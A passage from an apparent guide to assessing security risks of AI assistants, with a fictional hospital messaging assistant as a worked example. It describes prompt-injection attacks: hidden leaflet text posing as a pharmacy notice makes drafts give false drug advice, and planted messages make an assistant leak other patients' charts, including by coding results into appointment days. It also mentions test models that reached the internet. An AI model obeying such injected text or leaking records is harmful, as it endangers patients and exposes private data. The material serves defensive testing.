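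At the shop, the written scope should list the accounts, addresses and tools the tester may use, the kinds of attack allowed, the dates and the maximum number of messages. It should rule out everything else. If an AI agent generates the attacks, its instructions should contain the same limits, and the software around it should enforce them. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

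The safest target is a copy of the assistant with an invented inbox, dummy invoices and no connection to the payment program. The tester should own the outside mailbox and its domain, since an invented company name may belong to somebody. Before the first attack, she should try to reach a forbidden address from the copy and confirm that the connection fails, even if she believes the environment is closed, as Irregular and Anthropic both believed about theirs.

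Testing on an isolated copy is less realistic, because the copy may lack a mail rule or filter that the real assistant has. The tester should compare the two configurations and then, with permission, send one harmless planted message through the live system. The message could ask the assistant to add a particular word to its summary. If the word appears, the tester has shown, without putting an invoice at risk, that outside text can steer the live assistant.

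The stop conditions should be specific enough for a tired person to apply. The test ends if a real customer's name appears in a trace, if a message goes anywhere except the test mailbox, or if the assistant uses a tool outside the scope. Someone should watch the traces during the test and be able to switch everything off without asking the tester. The scope should also say who to call if data leaves the company, including at the weekend.

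## Deciding what to report and how to word it

The shop's assessor now has an attack graph, a list of powers the stranger could borrow, and a folder of settings, logs and test results. The head of accounts wants to know what to do about these findings.

Reachability, authority and evidence answer different questions, so a method that treats them as three measurements of the same thing can give absurd results.

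### Gates, scores and probabilities

The simplest way to combine the findings is to use reachability as a gate. If no path leads from the adversary's position to the technique, that adversary poses no current risk through it, however severe the harm would be. The gate needs a third result, "unknown", so that an unanswered question isn't treated as a "no".

Another method scores each finding, often from 0 to 3, and averages the scores. Suppose the shop now lets the email assistant write to anyone, and the assessor compares two thefts that a stranger might attempt by email.

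| | Salaries, through the payroll session | Invoices, through the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 0: the session never loads outside text | 3: anyone can email the department |
| Authority | 3: it can read every salary | 2: it can read one inbox and send mail |
| Published evidence | 3: incidents at other companies | 1: laboratory work only |
| Harm | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 |
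| Product | 0 | 12 |
| Gate, then harm | No current risk | 2 |

The average ranks the salary theft first, although the stranger can't reach the salaries. Averaging lets a high score in one row offset a zero in another, but a target's high value can't make up for the lack of a path to it. Giving reachability double weight corrects the order of this pair, with the salary theft at 1.8 against 2.2. But a reachable technique that scored 1 on everything else would then only tie with the salary theft.

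Multiplying preserves the zero, but it assumes that a 3 is three times as much as a 1, which nobody has shown. The product also shouldn't include the evidence row. If researchers publish a better attack next month and the evidence score rises to 2, the product for the invoices doubles to 24 even though nothing has changed at the shop.

The most ambitious method estimates the probability that each step of an attack succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, which it breaks into ATT&CK steps. It also estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the damage from a successful attack.

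For the invoices, suppose that 80% of a stranger's messages end up in a summary, the model obeys 15% of those it reads, and the send function accepts every address. Each message then succeeds with probability

> 0.8 × 0.15 × 1 = 0.12

Each factor has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the send function rejected all outside addresses, the last factor and the product would both be 0, so this method includes the gate as a special case.

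Nobody at the shop knows whether it will get closer to five such messages a year, which would mean 0.6 expected thefts, or 500, which would mean 60. The nine experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted had a similar problem. Their estimates of how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates for probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, but they argue that specific numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. Specific numbers help the shop too, because someone can check the 80% against the mail logs.

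For most deployments, it makes sense to apply the gate first and then rank the remaining threats by harm. The assessor can add a probability for any step that somebody has measured and describe the other steps in words.

### Four labels

Each finding also needs a label that shows how far the evidence goes. Four are enough.

| Label | Minimum evidence | Model sentence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
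| Demonstrated here | A test or incident in this deployment, or in a copy with the same relevant settings, in which the harm occurred; a saved trace | "On October 12, planted emails made the assistant send a dummy invoice to an outside mailbox in 7 of 60 attempts." | A fix, which needs its own test, or a new model, tool or filter |
| Reachable but untested | A record for every condition on the path, except that the model's obedience is assumed | "A stranger's email can lead the assistant to request a change of bank details, which an employee can approve without checking. Nobody has tested whether the model would do it." | A test, or a control that breaks the path |
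| Not reachable in this configuration | A named condition that breaks the path, proof that it is in force, and a list of who can change it | "As of October 12, a stranger's email can't reach salary data, because the payroll session loads no outside text. Only the payroll manager can change this." | Any change to the named condition |
| Unknown | A note of what is missing, who has it and who will ask | "Nobody has established whether the assistant's memory keeps text from outside mail. The supplier has the settings, and the head of accounts will request them by October 20." | The missing record, or the date passing without it |

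"Not reachable" is the label that people most often apply with too little evidence. It needs about as much support as a VEX justification does, and the fact that a model usually refuses planted instructions isn't enough. A published attack on another company's system doesn't justify the label "demonstrated here", whatever its maturity grade in ATLAS.

Some results don't fit any one label. If 60 planted emails all fail, the path still exists, but calling it "untested" would be false. The assessor should write "reachable; 60 attempts failed" and describe the attempts.

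Anything marked "unknown" needs a named owner and a date for resolving it. Otherwise, people can use the label to avoid awkward questions. The curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source program for transferring data, handles this well. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that every suspected vulnerability starts with the tag ASSESS. The maintainers replace it with a severity, or with NONE if they consider the problem an ordinary bug. Anyone can comment in the meantime, and a convincing objection can reopen an issue tagged NONE.

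### Keeping confidence apart from severity

Confidence is how sure the assessor is that a finding is correct, and severity is how bad the harm would be. Suppose the shop's original help chatbot prints its hidden instructions whenever a visitor asks, and the email assistant's memory might let a stranger redirect a payment. The assessor is certain of the chatbot finding, which would cause minor embarrassment, but unsure of the memory finding, which could cost several thousand pounds. If she combines confidence and severity into one rating and both findings come out "medium", the head of accounts can't tell that the chatbot can wait and that he should phone the supplier about the memory today.

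In May 2026, someone ran Anthropic's Mythos model on curl's code, and it listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, curl's team upheld one of them, at low severity. Three of the others were limits already described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

A larger batch came in November from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source projects for flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts on the 45 claimed vulnerabilities in that batch.

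| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all at low severity | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, so a reader could trust its reports that something was wrong with the code. But it was usually wrong to classify the problem as a security threat, at least by curl's standards. Those standards had recently become stricter, which partly explains the low confirmation rate. Stenberg thinks the reports are high in quality but label far too many problems as vulnerabilities.

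An assessor who has just made an attack work is prone to the same mistake. Getting the model to obey is exciting, which makes it easy to forget that the attack must also cause someone a loss.

### What standard scores leave out

A buyer or auditor may ask for a standard score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), now in version 4, rates severity from 0 to 10. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree that ends in an action, such as patching immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, is at version 0.8 and starts from a CVSS score.

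| | CVSS v4 | SSVC, for organisations running the software | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Whether the attacker needs network, nearby, local or physical access | Whether the system's exposure is small, controlled or open | Through the CVSS score |
| Privileges | What the attacker must already have: none, low or high | No separate question | Through the CVSS score |
| Exploitation | Attacks reported, proof of concept, or neither | Active, public proof of concept, or none | A threat multiplier |
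| Additions for agents | None | None | Ten factors that amplify the score |

For the theft of invoices, an assessor using CVSS would correctly record that the stranger attacks over the network and needs no privileges. Those entries describe what she has before the attack. CVSS has no field for the powers she borrows from the assistant. They are reflected only in the impact ratings, so an assessor who hasn't worked out what the assistant can do will probably get those ratings wrong.

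Exposure is harder to rate with SSVC. Someone could reasonably rate the email assistant's exposure as small because only employees can log in, and overlook that it reads mail from strangers. CVSS also has no field suited to a model that obeys 7 times in 60, because it only allows attack complexity to be low or high.

Both systems were also designed to score software flaws. The email assistant is dangerous because of how its normal features combine, so a scorer looking for a flaw might find nothing to score.

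An organisation can adjust a supplier's CVSS score to its own circumstances, which would deal with some of this. In practice, though, it is tempting to copy the published number.

AIVSS deals with agents directly, and OWASP intends it to cover problems such as manipulated memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. It is therefore a useful prompt when the assessor decides how bad a harm could get. But its ten factors amplify a CVSS score, so a mistake about exposure in that score also makes the AIVSS score wrong. The document also contains scores for its ten core risks, such as tool misuse, but copying one into a finding would be a mistake because nobody calculated it for the shop. Its method section includes a caveat about treating ordinal scores as if the gaps between them were equal.

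Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl team has given up on CVSS and rates vulnerabilities only as low, medium, high or critical. The shop could do the same. If a buyer insists on a number, the assessor can supply it next to the label.

### How much proof a report needs

Security people disagree about whether to report a harm that nobody has demonstrated. Some would report only demonstrated harms, because every unsupported report takes up a reviewer's time. Others would report a plausible severe harm early, because tests miss some harms and others are too dangerous to test.

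The curl project is the best-known example of how invalid reports can burden maintainers. In January 2026 it received 20 submissions to its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. None described a vulnerability, and the project then ended the scheme. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) quotes curl founder Daniel Stenberg's rule that people should report a flaw only if they understand it and can reproduce it.

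The invented reports then mostly disappeared, but the workload grew. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The project announced that it would stop handling vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, except for paying customers, so its maintainers could rest (OpenNET news item, *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*). Assessing one report can take hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), and better reports take longer.

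In January, curl was a fair example of reviewers overwhelmed by nonsense reports, and people often cite it as one, but Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) describes the later reports as typically accurate. Many include a working reproduction, which now takes a reporter "just a prompt or two", so a rule requiring one would have let most of them through. Many also lack a believable victim, because they involve combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use (Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

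Microsoft and Google ask for something close to that. Google's reward criteria for AI products, published in October 2023, cover prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or property. They exclude getting a product to produce false or offensive content in one's own session. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems requires a specific security impact, such as stealing another user's data, and rates a flaw as more serious if the victim doesn't have to click anything. These standards are demanding, but a researcher can usually meet them safely with two test accounts. A report on the shop's email assistant would qualify under these criteria, but one on its original help chatbot probably wouldn't.

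A good demonstration also prompts action. In October, curl fixed an upload-handling flaw that could let an attacker run code. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, calls it one of curl's worst flaws in a long time and praises the report, which included a complete environment for reproducing the attack. The project moved its next release forward by a few weeks as a result.

The case for reporting earlier is strongest where nobody can run such a test. The shop, for example, can't safely let a stranger try to empty its bank account. In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling AI agents that get out of control. They recommend using AI systems for attack testing only where a system that strayed out of scope couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under a rule of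 "demonstrated harm only", a weakness in a system too important to test that way would go unreported until an attacker exploited it.

Supporters of early reporting have a weaker answer to the objection that researchers exaggerate. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem. If plausibility is the only requirement for reporting, people will find nearly everything plausible and severe.

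Labels settle much of what to report and how to word it. When an assessor labels a threat "reachable but untested", readers know that she has checked the path but hasn't seen the harm, so they don't have to spend a day finding out that there is no demonstration. She also has to check each condition before using the label, which rules out many reports that merely sound alarming.

How much proof the reader should want also depends on what the report asks for. If an attack would succeed with probability *p*, cause a loss *H*, and cost *C* to prevent, prevention is worth it when

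> *p* × *H* > *C*, so *p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose a false change of bank details would cost the shop £40,000, and *p* is the probability of that happening. Nobody at the shop uses the assistant's permission to make such changes, and removing it would cost £50 in staff time, so removal is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.1%. Postponing the whole assistant would cost £8,000, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 20%. The assessor should report the permission now, without a test, but run a test before recommending the delay.

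Ten reports a day would overwhelm a small team, even if every one were honest and well labelled. So when a report goes to people outside the organisation, the assessor should do whatever checking she safely can before asking them to do it. Within the organisation she can raise concerns sooner, because the head of accounts asked for the assessment and is hearing from only one assessor.

### Writing and sending the finding

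curl asks reporters to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in a long AI-generated explanation. A finding about an agent should follow the same advice. The assessor might begin like this and put the traces and settings in an appendix:

> Anyone who can email the accounts department can make the assistant send customers' invoices to an outside address. This worked in 7 of 60 attempts in this deployment on October 12. The severity is high because the invoices contain bank details. Limiting the send function to company addresses would stop this.

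"The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection (high)" is shorter, but the head of accounts couldn't do anything with it.

The finding should go to people who can act on it, and they may not be the same people who would suffer the harm.

| Recipient | What they can do | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever can change the permission or setting | Break the path | The administrator limits the send function |
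| The owner of the harm | Judge its severity, and accept or refuse what remains | The head of accounts decides whether the assistant may go on reading outside mail |
| The supplier | Fix what the customer can't change | The supplier repairs a send function that ignores the limit for copied recipients |

If only the administrator receives the finding, he may put off the fix until a quiet week because he doesn't know what is in the invoices. The head of accounts knows what is in them but may have no access to the settings. It is usually best to send both the same page, naming one person to make the fix and another to decide whether to accept any remaining risk.

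Reporting to suppliers needs more preparation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that participants stressed access to useful evidence. Before signing a contract, the shop should find out who at the supplier receives security reports and how soon they reply.

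Sometimes the assessor must also tell an outsider, for instance if her test sends a message to a real company by mistake. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the agencies' practices call for notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who weren't its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. Parnes's (2026) TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. That seems to overstate the text's shortcomings, although the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't enforce them.

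They are only partly relevant to an ordinary assessment, since they concern incidents and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. They also treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, so the stranger's theft of invoices wouldn't by itself count as what they call a control incident, though an accounting agent running up a huge bill by itself might. The most useful idea for an assessor is the near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If the assistant tries to delete unpaid invoices without being asked, and fails only because it lacks permission, the shop should report that internally even though no harm was done.

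The assessor should also consider who else can read the report. Since October 26, Stenberg's project has handled low and medium vulnerabilities in public, which lets more people help with them, and kept high and critical ones private. The shop has less reason to publish anything about its own settings before fixing them.

The appendix contains emails that made the assistant send out invoices. If the assessor emails the appendix to the accounts department, the assistant will read it along with everything else in the inbox and could send out invoices again, so she should deliver it some other way.

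## A worked assessment of a hospital messaging assistant

The hospital in this example, its assistant, its patients and every figure about them are fictional. The assistant's design follows tools that real hospitals use.

The assistant helps nurses answer messages that patients send through the hospital's patient portal. When a message arrives, the assistant reads it and any attachments, looks up the patient's chart and drafts a reply. It can also book an appointment. A nurse reads each draft, edits it if necessary, and approves it. A vendor hosts the model.

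Human review is common in real tools of this kind. *Never terse, always on*, an American Medical Association article, reports that Ochsner Health requires a member of the care team to review each AI-drafted message before it goes out. Patients see a footer explaining that software generated part of the message and that their clinician edited and approved it.

At least one real tool gives the model less to read. It skips messages that have attachments or come from a proxy, such as a parent writing for a child, and gives the model only selected parts of the chart. The fictional hospital's IT department instead copied a nurse's permissions to the assistant's service account, so the account can read all 40,000 charts.

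The assessor draws the data flows and notes five other facts:

- The chart search accepts any name or record number that the model supplies.
- The portal sends a reply only to the account that wrote the message, and displays it as plain text.
- The booking tool books appointments only for that account, but it has a free-text "reason for visit" that the patient can read. Nobody approves bookings.
- The assistant keeps no memory between sessions.
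- The portal files every message, attachment and sent reply in the patient's chart.

### Six techniques

The assessor selects six techniques from ATLAS 2026.07 and fills in this table.

| Technique | Position | Path | Authority | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Author of a document that a patient attaches | Hidden text makes the model draft false advice, and a nurse approves it | Write to patients in the hospital's name | 6 of 120 planted attachments changed the draft; no test of the nurses' review | Reachable; drafts changed, harm not yet shown |
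| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Anyone who can log in as a patient | A message makes the model look up somebody else's chart and put the details in a reply or booking | Read 40,000 charts, draft replies, book appointments | 0 of 120 attempts through replies; no test of bookings | Reachable; 120 attempts through replies failed, bookings untested |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Anyone who can log in as a patient | Broken: the software stores no memory for the next session | None | Exported settings and traces of consecutive sessions | Not reachable in this configuration |
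| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Anyone who can alter the vendor's training data | Unknown | Possibly influence every draft | A contract clause | Unknown |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Anyone who can log in as a patient | A message makes the model search charts for passwords and return them in a reply or booking | Read charts, but not staff email, shared drives or configuration files | Exported permissions; a search that found 14 passwords in charts | Reachable but untested |
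| Cost Harvesting: Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) | Anyone who can log in as a patient | A message makes the model call its tools as often as the software allows | Spend the hospital's AI budget | Exported limits and the vendor's prices | Reachable but untested |

None of these labels comes from MITRE's maturity grades. MITRE grades both exfiltration and training-data poisoning Realized, yet the assessor knows a lot about one and almost nothing about the other. The labels also don't depend on Rahi and colleagues' count of how many known healthcare attackers use each technique.

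Permissions greatly limit credential harvesting, because the assistant can't open the places where staff keep most of their passwords. The 14 passwords the assessor found were in charts. Thirteen were portal passwords that patients had typed into messages to the clinic. The last was a nurse's login for an outside laboratory's website, and anyone who used that login could see other patients' results. The hospital should change all 14 the day they are found, whatever it decides about the assistant.

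The risk to the budget is easier to calculate. An ordinary draft costs 5 cents, but a message that triggers the maximum of 40 tool calls would cost $1. The portal accepts ten messages a day from each account, so one malicious patient could waste $300 in a 30-day month. The hospital normally spends $1,500 a month and has a cap of $2,000, so it would take two such patients to use up the remaining $500. The drafts would then stop until the next month, and the nurses would have to write every reply themselves.

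A flood of messages would also waste the nurses' time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, found that the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response. This gave staff more to review even though no one was attacking the system. ATLAS covers deliberate attempts to waste reviewers' time under a separate technique, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), so the assessor should not combine that risk with the $300.

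### Interpreting the two tests

The tester attacked a copy of the assistant that used fictional patients. Other hospitals may soon have help running similar tests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has written initial code for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and plans to release it publicly.

For the first test, the tester pretended to be a company that sells a herbal supplement. In the scenario, the company publishes a leaflet with hidden instructions for AI assistants to describe the supplement as safe with any medicine. A patient who takes a blood thinner attaches the leaflet to a message and asks whether she can use the supplement. The correct answer is no, because the supplement interacts with her blood thinner.

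With the hidden text present, the assistant said yes in 6 of 120 drafts (5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%). When the tester removed the text and repeated the requests, the assistant never said yes, so the hidden text almost certainly caused the errors.

But the 5% is an average over the tester's mix of attacks. She tried 12 tricks, with ten wordings of each, and all six successes came from making the hidden text look like a notice from the hospital's pharmacy. That trick worked 6 times out of 10, with an interval of roughly 26% to 88%. A company that discovered it would have no reason to use the other 11, so the report should give the result for this trick as well as the average.

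In the second test, the tester logged in as one fictional patient and tried to get another's test results. None of the 120 drafts contained them, which puts an upper bound of about 2.5% on the success rate for this mix of attacks. She tried each kind of attack only ten times, so the upper bound for any single kind is about 26%.

The traces also show that the model opened the other patient's chart in four of the 120 attempts but left the results out of the draft. The chart search therefore did nothing to stop the attack. The copy had no connection to the hospital's appointment system, so the test provides no evidence about bookings.

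The head of nursing has good reason to deal with the theft path before the leaflet, even though the figures are 0% for theft and 5% for the leaflet. A successful theft could expose any of the 40,000 charts, which is a greater harm than misleading the patients who attach the leaflet. The theft path is also easier to close.

### What a nurse can notice

The hardest judgement is whether the nurses' approval blocks either path. The software can't send a reply without it, which the assessor checked by leaving several drafts unapproved overnight. None went out. It remains uncertain whether a nurse would recognise a bad draft.

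According to the hospital's logs, the median time between opening a draft and approving it is 14 seconds. That is long enough to read a short reply, but not to read a six-page leaflet or look up a drug interaction. A nurse might already know that the supplement is dangerous, but the assessor can't rely on that.

NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians only about 20 seconds per message. If this hospital saves a similar amount, an extra 20-second check on every draft would cancel the saving. It would make more sense to require the extra check only when a message has an attachment or the reply discusses medicines.

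A nurse seems more likely to spot another patient's records if the reply includes that patient's name. The adversary doesn't need the name, because she already knows whose chart she asked for, so she can tell the assistant to leave it out and write as if the results were her own. A nurse who reads "your biopsy was benign" has no reason to be suspicious unless she opens the sender's chart and finds no biopsy. If the approval screen listed every chart the assistant had opened, the nurse could see the problem in a few seconds.

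The assessor therefore doesn't count the approval as breaking either path.

The hospital could put some altered drafts for fictional patients in the nurses' queue, with the head of nursing's permission, and count how many they approve. This would be better than estimating the chance that a bad draft goes out from the New York figures. Staff there used only 19.4% of their drafts, and 5% of 19.4% is about 1%, but this calculation assumes that the fictional hospital's nurses behave like the New York staff and are as likely to use an altered draft as any other. Changes to the tool's prompts also raised use in New York from 12% to 20%, so the estimate could become too low as soon as the drafts improved.

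### The chart as a memory

Memory poisoning should be the easiest threat in the table to assess. The vendor offers a memory feature, but the hospital has switched it off, and only two IT administrators can switch it on. Traces from consecutive sessions for the same test patient show nothing carried over. This is good evidence that the threat is "not reachable in this configuration".

However, the portal files attachments in the chart, and the assistant reads the chart. Suppose a patient sends the supplement leaflet in January. In March she asks about a cough medicine. The assistant retrieves the leaflet while looking for her current medicines, and the hidden text affects a draft that has nothing to do with the supplement.

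More than one ATLAS entry could cover this attack. The Memory entry describes a feature that remembers information across chat sessions. MITRE's recommended mitigation, Memory Hardening (AML.M0031), also protects stored chat history, so an assessor could argue that the chart counts as memory. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) fits better, because it concerns harmful content in a data source that an agent consults. MITRE grades it only Feasible. Because the leaflet enters through a public-facing application, the attack may also count as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), which MITRE grades Demonstrated.

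The wording of the report matters more than the choice of entry. If the report lists only "memory poisoning: not reachable", the head of nursing will probably assume that a malicious attachment becomes harmless when the session ends. The assessor should keep that label and add a sentence to the prompt injection finding: "Hidden text in an attachment stays in the patient's chart and can affect later drafts until someone removes it." The hospital could also exclude old attachments from the chart search.

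### What only the vendor knows

The vendor trained its model on clinical messages, but the hospital doesn't know where they came from or who could change them. Testing at the hospital couldn't rule out poisoned training data, because such data can make a model misbehave only on specific inputs, which the tester would have to guess.

In the contract, the vendor promises not to train its model on the hospital's messages. But the exported settings show that the software sends nurses' edits to the vendor for "quality improvement". If the vendor uses these edits for training, any patient might be able to influence the model by sending messages that lead nurses to make particular corrections. MITRE's description of the technique includes manipulating feedback. A patient would probably need to send many messages to have any effect, but the adversary could be anybody with a portal account, not just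 somebody with access to the vendor's data.

The assessor should ask the vendor three questions:

1. Do the nurses' edits ever enter a training set, and which setting or record shows this?
2. Where did the other training data come from, and who could alter it?
3. What tests has the vendor run for behaviour that appears only on particular inputs?

The hospital's purchasing manager is responsible for getting the answers by October 16, and the label stays "unknown" until then. A record showing that the edits never enter training would rule out patients but leave the other two questions open. An email saying "we take data security seriously" wouldn't answer any of them.

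### One complete finding

This is how the second row of the table would appear in the report.

A patient may be able to obtain another patient's medical records by logging in to the portal and sending a message that tells the assistant to look up that person's chart. The assistant's service account can read all 40,000 charts, while a patient can normally read only the parts of their own chart that the portal displays. The details could come back in a reply, if a nurse approves it, or in the "reason for visit" of an appointment, which nobody approves. This is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) in ATLAS 2026.07, and we label it reachable. On September 16, 2026, we made 120 attempts to get another patient's test results into a reply, using a copy of the assistant with fictional patients. All 120 failed, but the assistant opened the other patient's chart in four of them, and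 similar attempts could still succeed up to about 2.5% of the time. We have not tested bookings. We rate the severity as high because one success could reveal a diagnosis to a relative, an employer or a former partner. We have high confidence that the assistant can open any chart, because the settings and traces in the appendix agree, but low confidence in our estimate of how often an attack would succeed. We recommend having the portal software choose the chart, so that the model can't request another one, and disconnecting the booking tool until this is done. The head of IT is responsible for both changes, with the chart restriction due by September 30, and the head of nursing decides whether the assistant may keep drafting replies until then. We recommend reassessing this finding after any change to the chart permissions, the booking tool, the approval step or the model. The appendix should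 not be filed in a patient's chart or sent through the portal.

Disconnecting the booking tool for two weeks is inconvenient, but it closes a leak that a fixed list of reasons for visit would leave open. The assessor had first thought of replacing the free-text reason with such a list so the hospital could keep the tool. The list would prevent the assistant from copying out a whole test result, but a message could still say "book Monday if she is pregnant and Tuesday if she isn't", and the day of the appointment would reveal whether she was pregnant.

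### Changing two settings

Now suppose the hospital considers two changes to the original configuration, one at a time.

| Technique | Replies sent without approval | Chart access limited to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Changed drafts reach patients; "demonstrated here" after a rerun confirms this | No change |
| Exfiltration through a tool | Replies become easier to exploit; bookings stay the same | Other patients' charts become unreachable; hidden notes in the sender's chart don't |
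| Memory poisoning | Still not reachable | Still not reachable |
| Training-data poisoning | Still unknown, but nobody would catch the errors | Still unknown |
| Credential harvesting | Replies become easier to exploit | Only passwords in the sender's own chart remain |
| Resource consumption | Same cost, but no review time wasted | Same limit of $1 per message |

### Sending replies without approval

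Letting the assistant reply without clinician review would be an unusual step for a hospital. Patient Care Online (2026), reporting on a study of how much editing AI-drafted replies need, quotes a clinician who doesn't expect patient portals to respond without that review.

The assessment of prompt injection changes the most, because the test already showed the assistant writing the false advice and its drafts now go straight to patients. The tester should rerun the successful messages with automatic sending switched on, and the label becomes "demonstrated here" if one arrives in a test patient's account. If 40 patients a year attached a leaflet that used the pharmacy trick, about 24 of them would receive the false advice, though the interval runs from about 10 to 35.

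The exfiltration test result would still be 0 of 120, but the adversary could keep trying without a nurse reading the drafts. At ten messages a day, she could make 120 attempts in 12 days. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, she would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a nurse who approved a disguised result might notice that a patient kept asking strange questions about a neighbour, so removing the approval step also removes a chance to detect the attack.

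The hospital might want to automate only simple messages, such as appointment confirmations. MITRE's mitigation on human approval (AML.M0029) supports this in principle, since it suggests less oversight for minor, repetitive tasks. But the model shouldn't decide which replies are simple, because hidden text could influence its choice. The software could instead send a fixed template with only the date, time and clinic filled in.

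### Limiting charts to the sender

The hospital restores the approval step and limits the assistant to the chart of the patient who sent the message. The portal identifies the user at login, so it can load the right chart before the model reads anything. The model no longer has a search function that accepts names.

This blocks access to other patients' charts through both replies and bookings. The assessor can verify it by using the assistant's credentials to request another patient's record and checking that the chart system rejects the request. This test is much better evidence than the 120 failed attempts because its result doesn't depend on how the model responds.

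ATLAS has several mitigations for an agent's permissions, and choosing the wrong one would leave the problem in place. Under AML.M0027, an agent acting for a user shouldn't have permissions that the user lacks. The assistant already complies, because the nurse it acts for can open all 40,000 charts. AML.M0026 is more useful here because it limits an agent to the permissions its task requires, and replying to one patient rarely requires another patient's chart.

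An exception is a parent who writes about a child. If the software loads the chart of whoever logged in, the assistant will be given the mother's medicines when she asks about her son's, and the draft could be dangerously wrong. The portal should load the chart of the patient the message concerns, after checking that the sender is an approved proxy. Until that works, the assistant should skip messages from proxies.

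Limiting access doesn't change the prompt injection finding. The injection in the leaflet didn't require access to another patient's chart, so 6 of 120 is still the best available result. Limiting access also leaves the laboratory login in the chart where the nurse saved it, which is another reason to change that password immediately.

The new limit leaves a smaller exfiltration risk. Someone else can log in as the patient, such as a controlling partner who has demanded her password. The portal hides certain notes, such as a doctor's note that the patient may be experiencing abuse at home, but the assistant can read the whole chart. The partner could ask it what the doctor wrote, and the nurse would see what looked like a patient asking about her own care. The hospital can close this path by giving the assistant only what the portal already shows the patient. Some drafts would be less helpful,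 but the nurse could look up the missing details.
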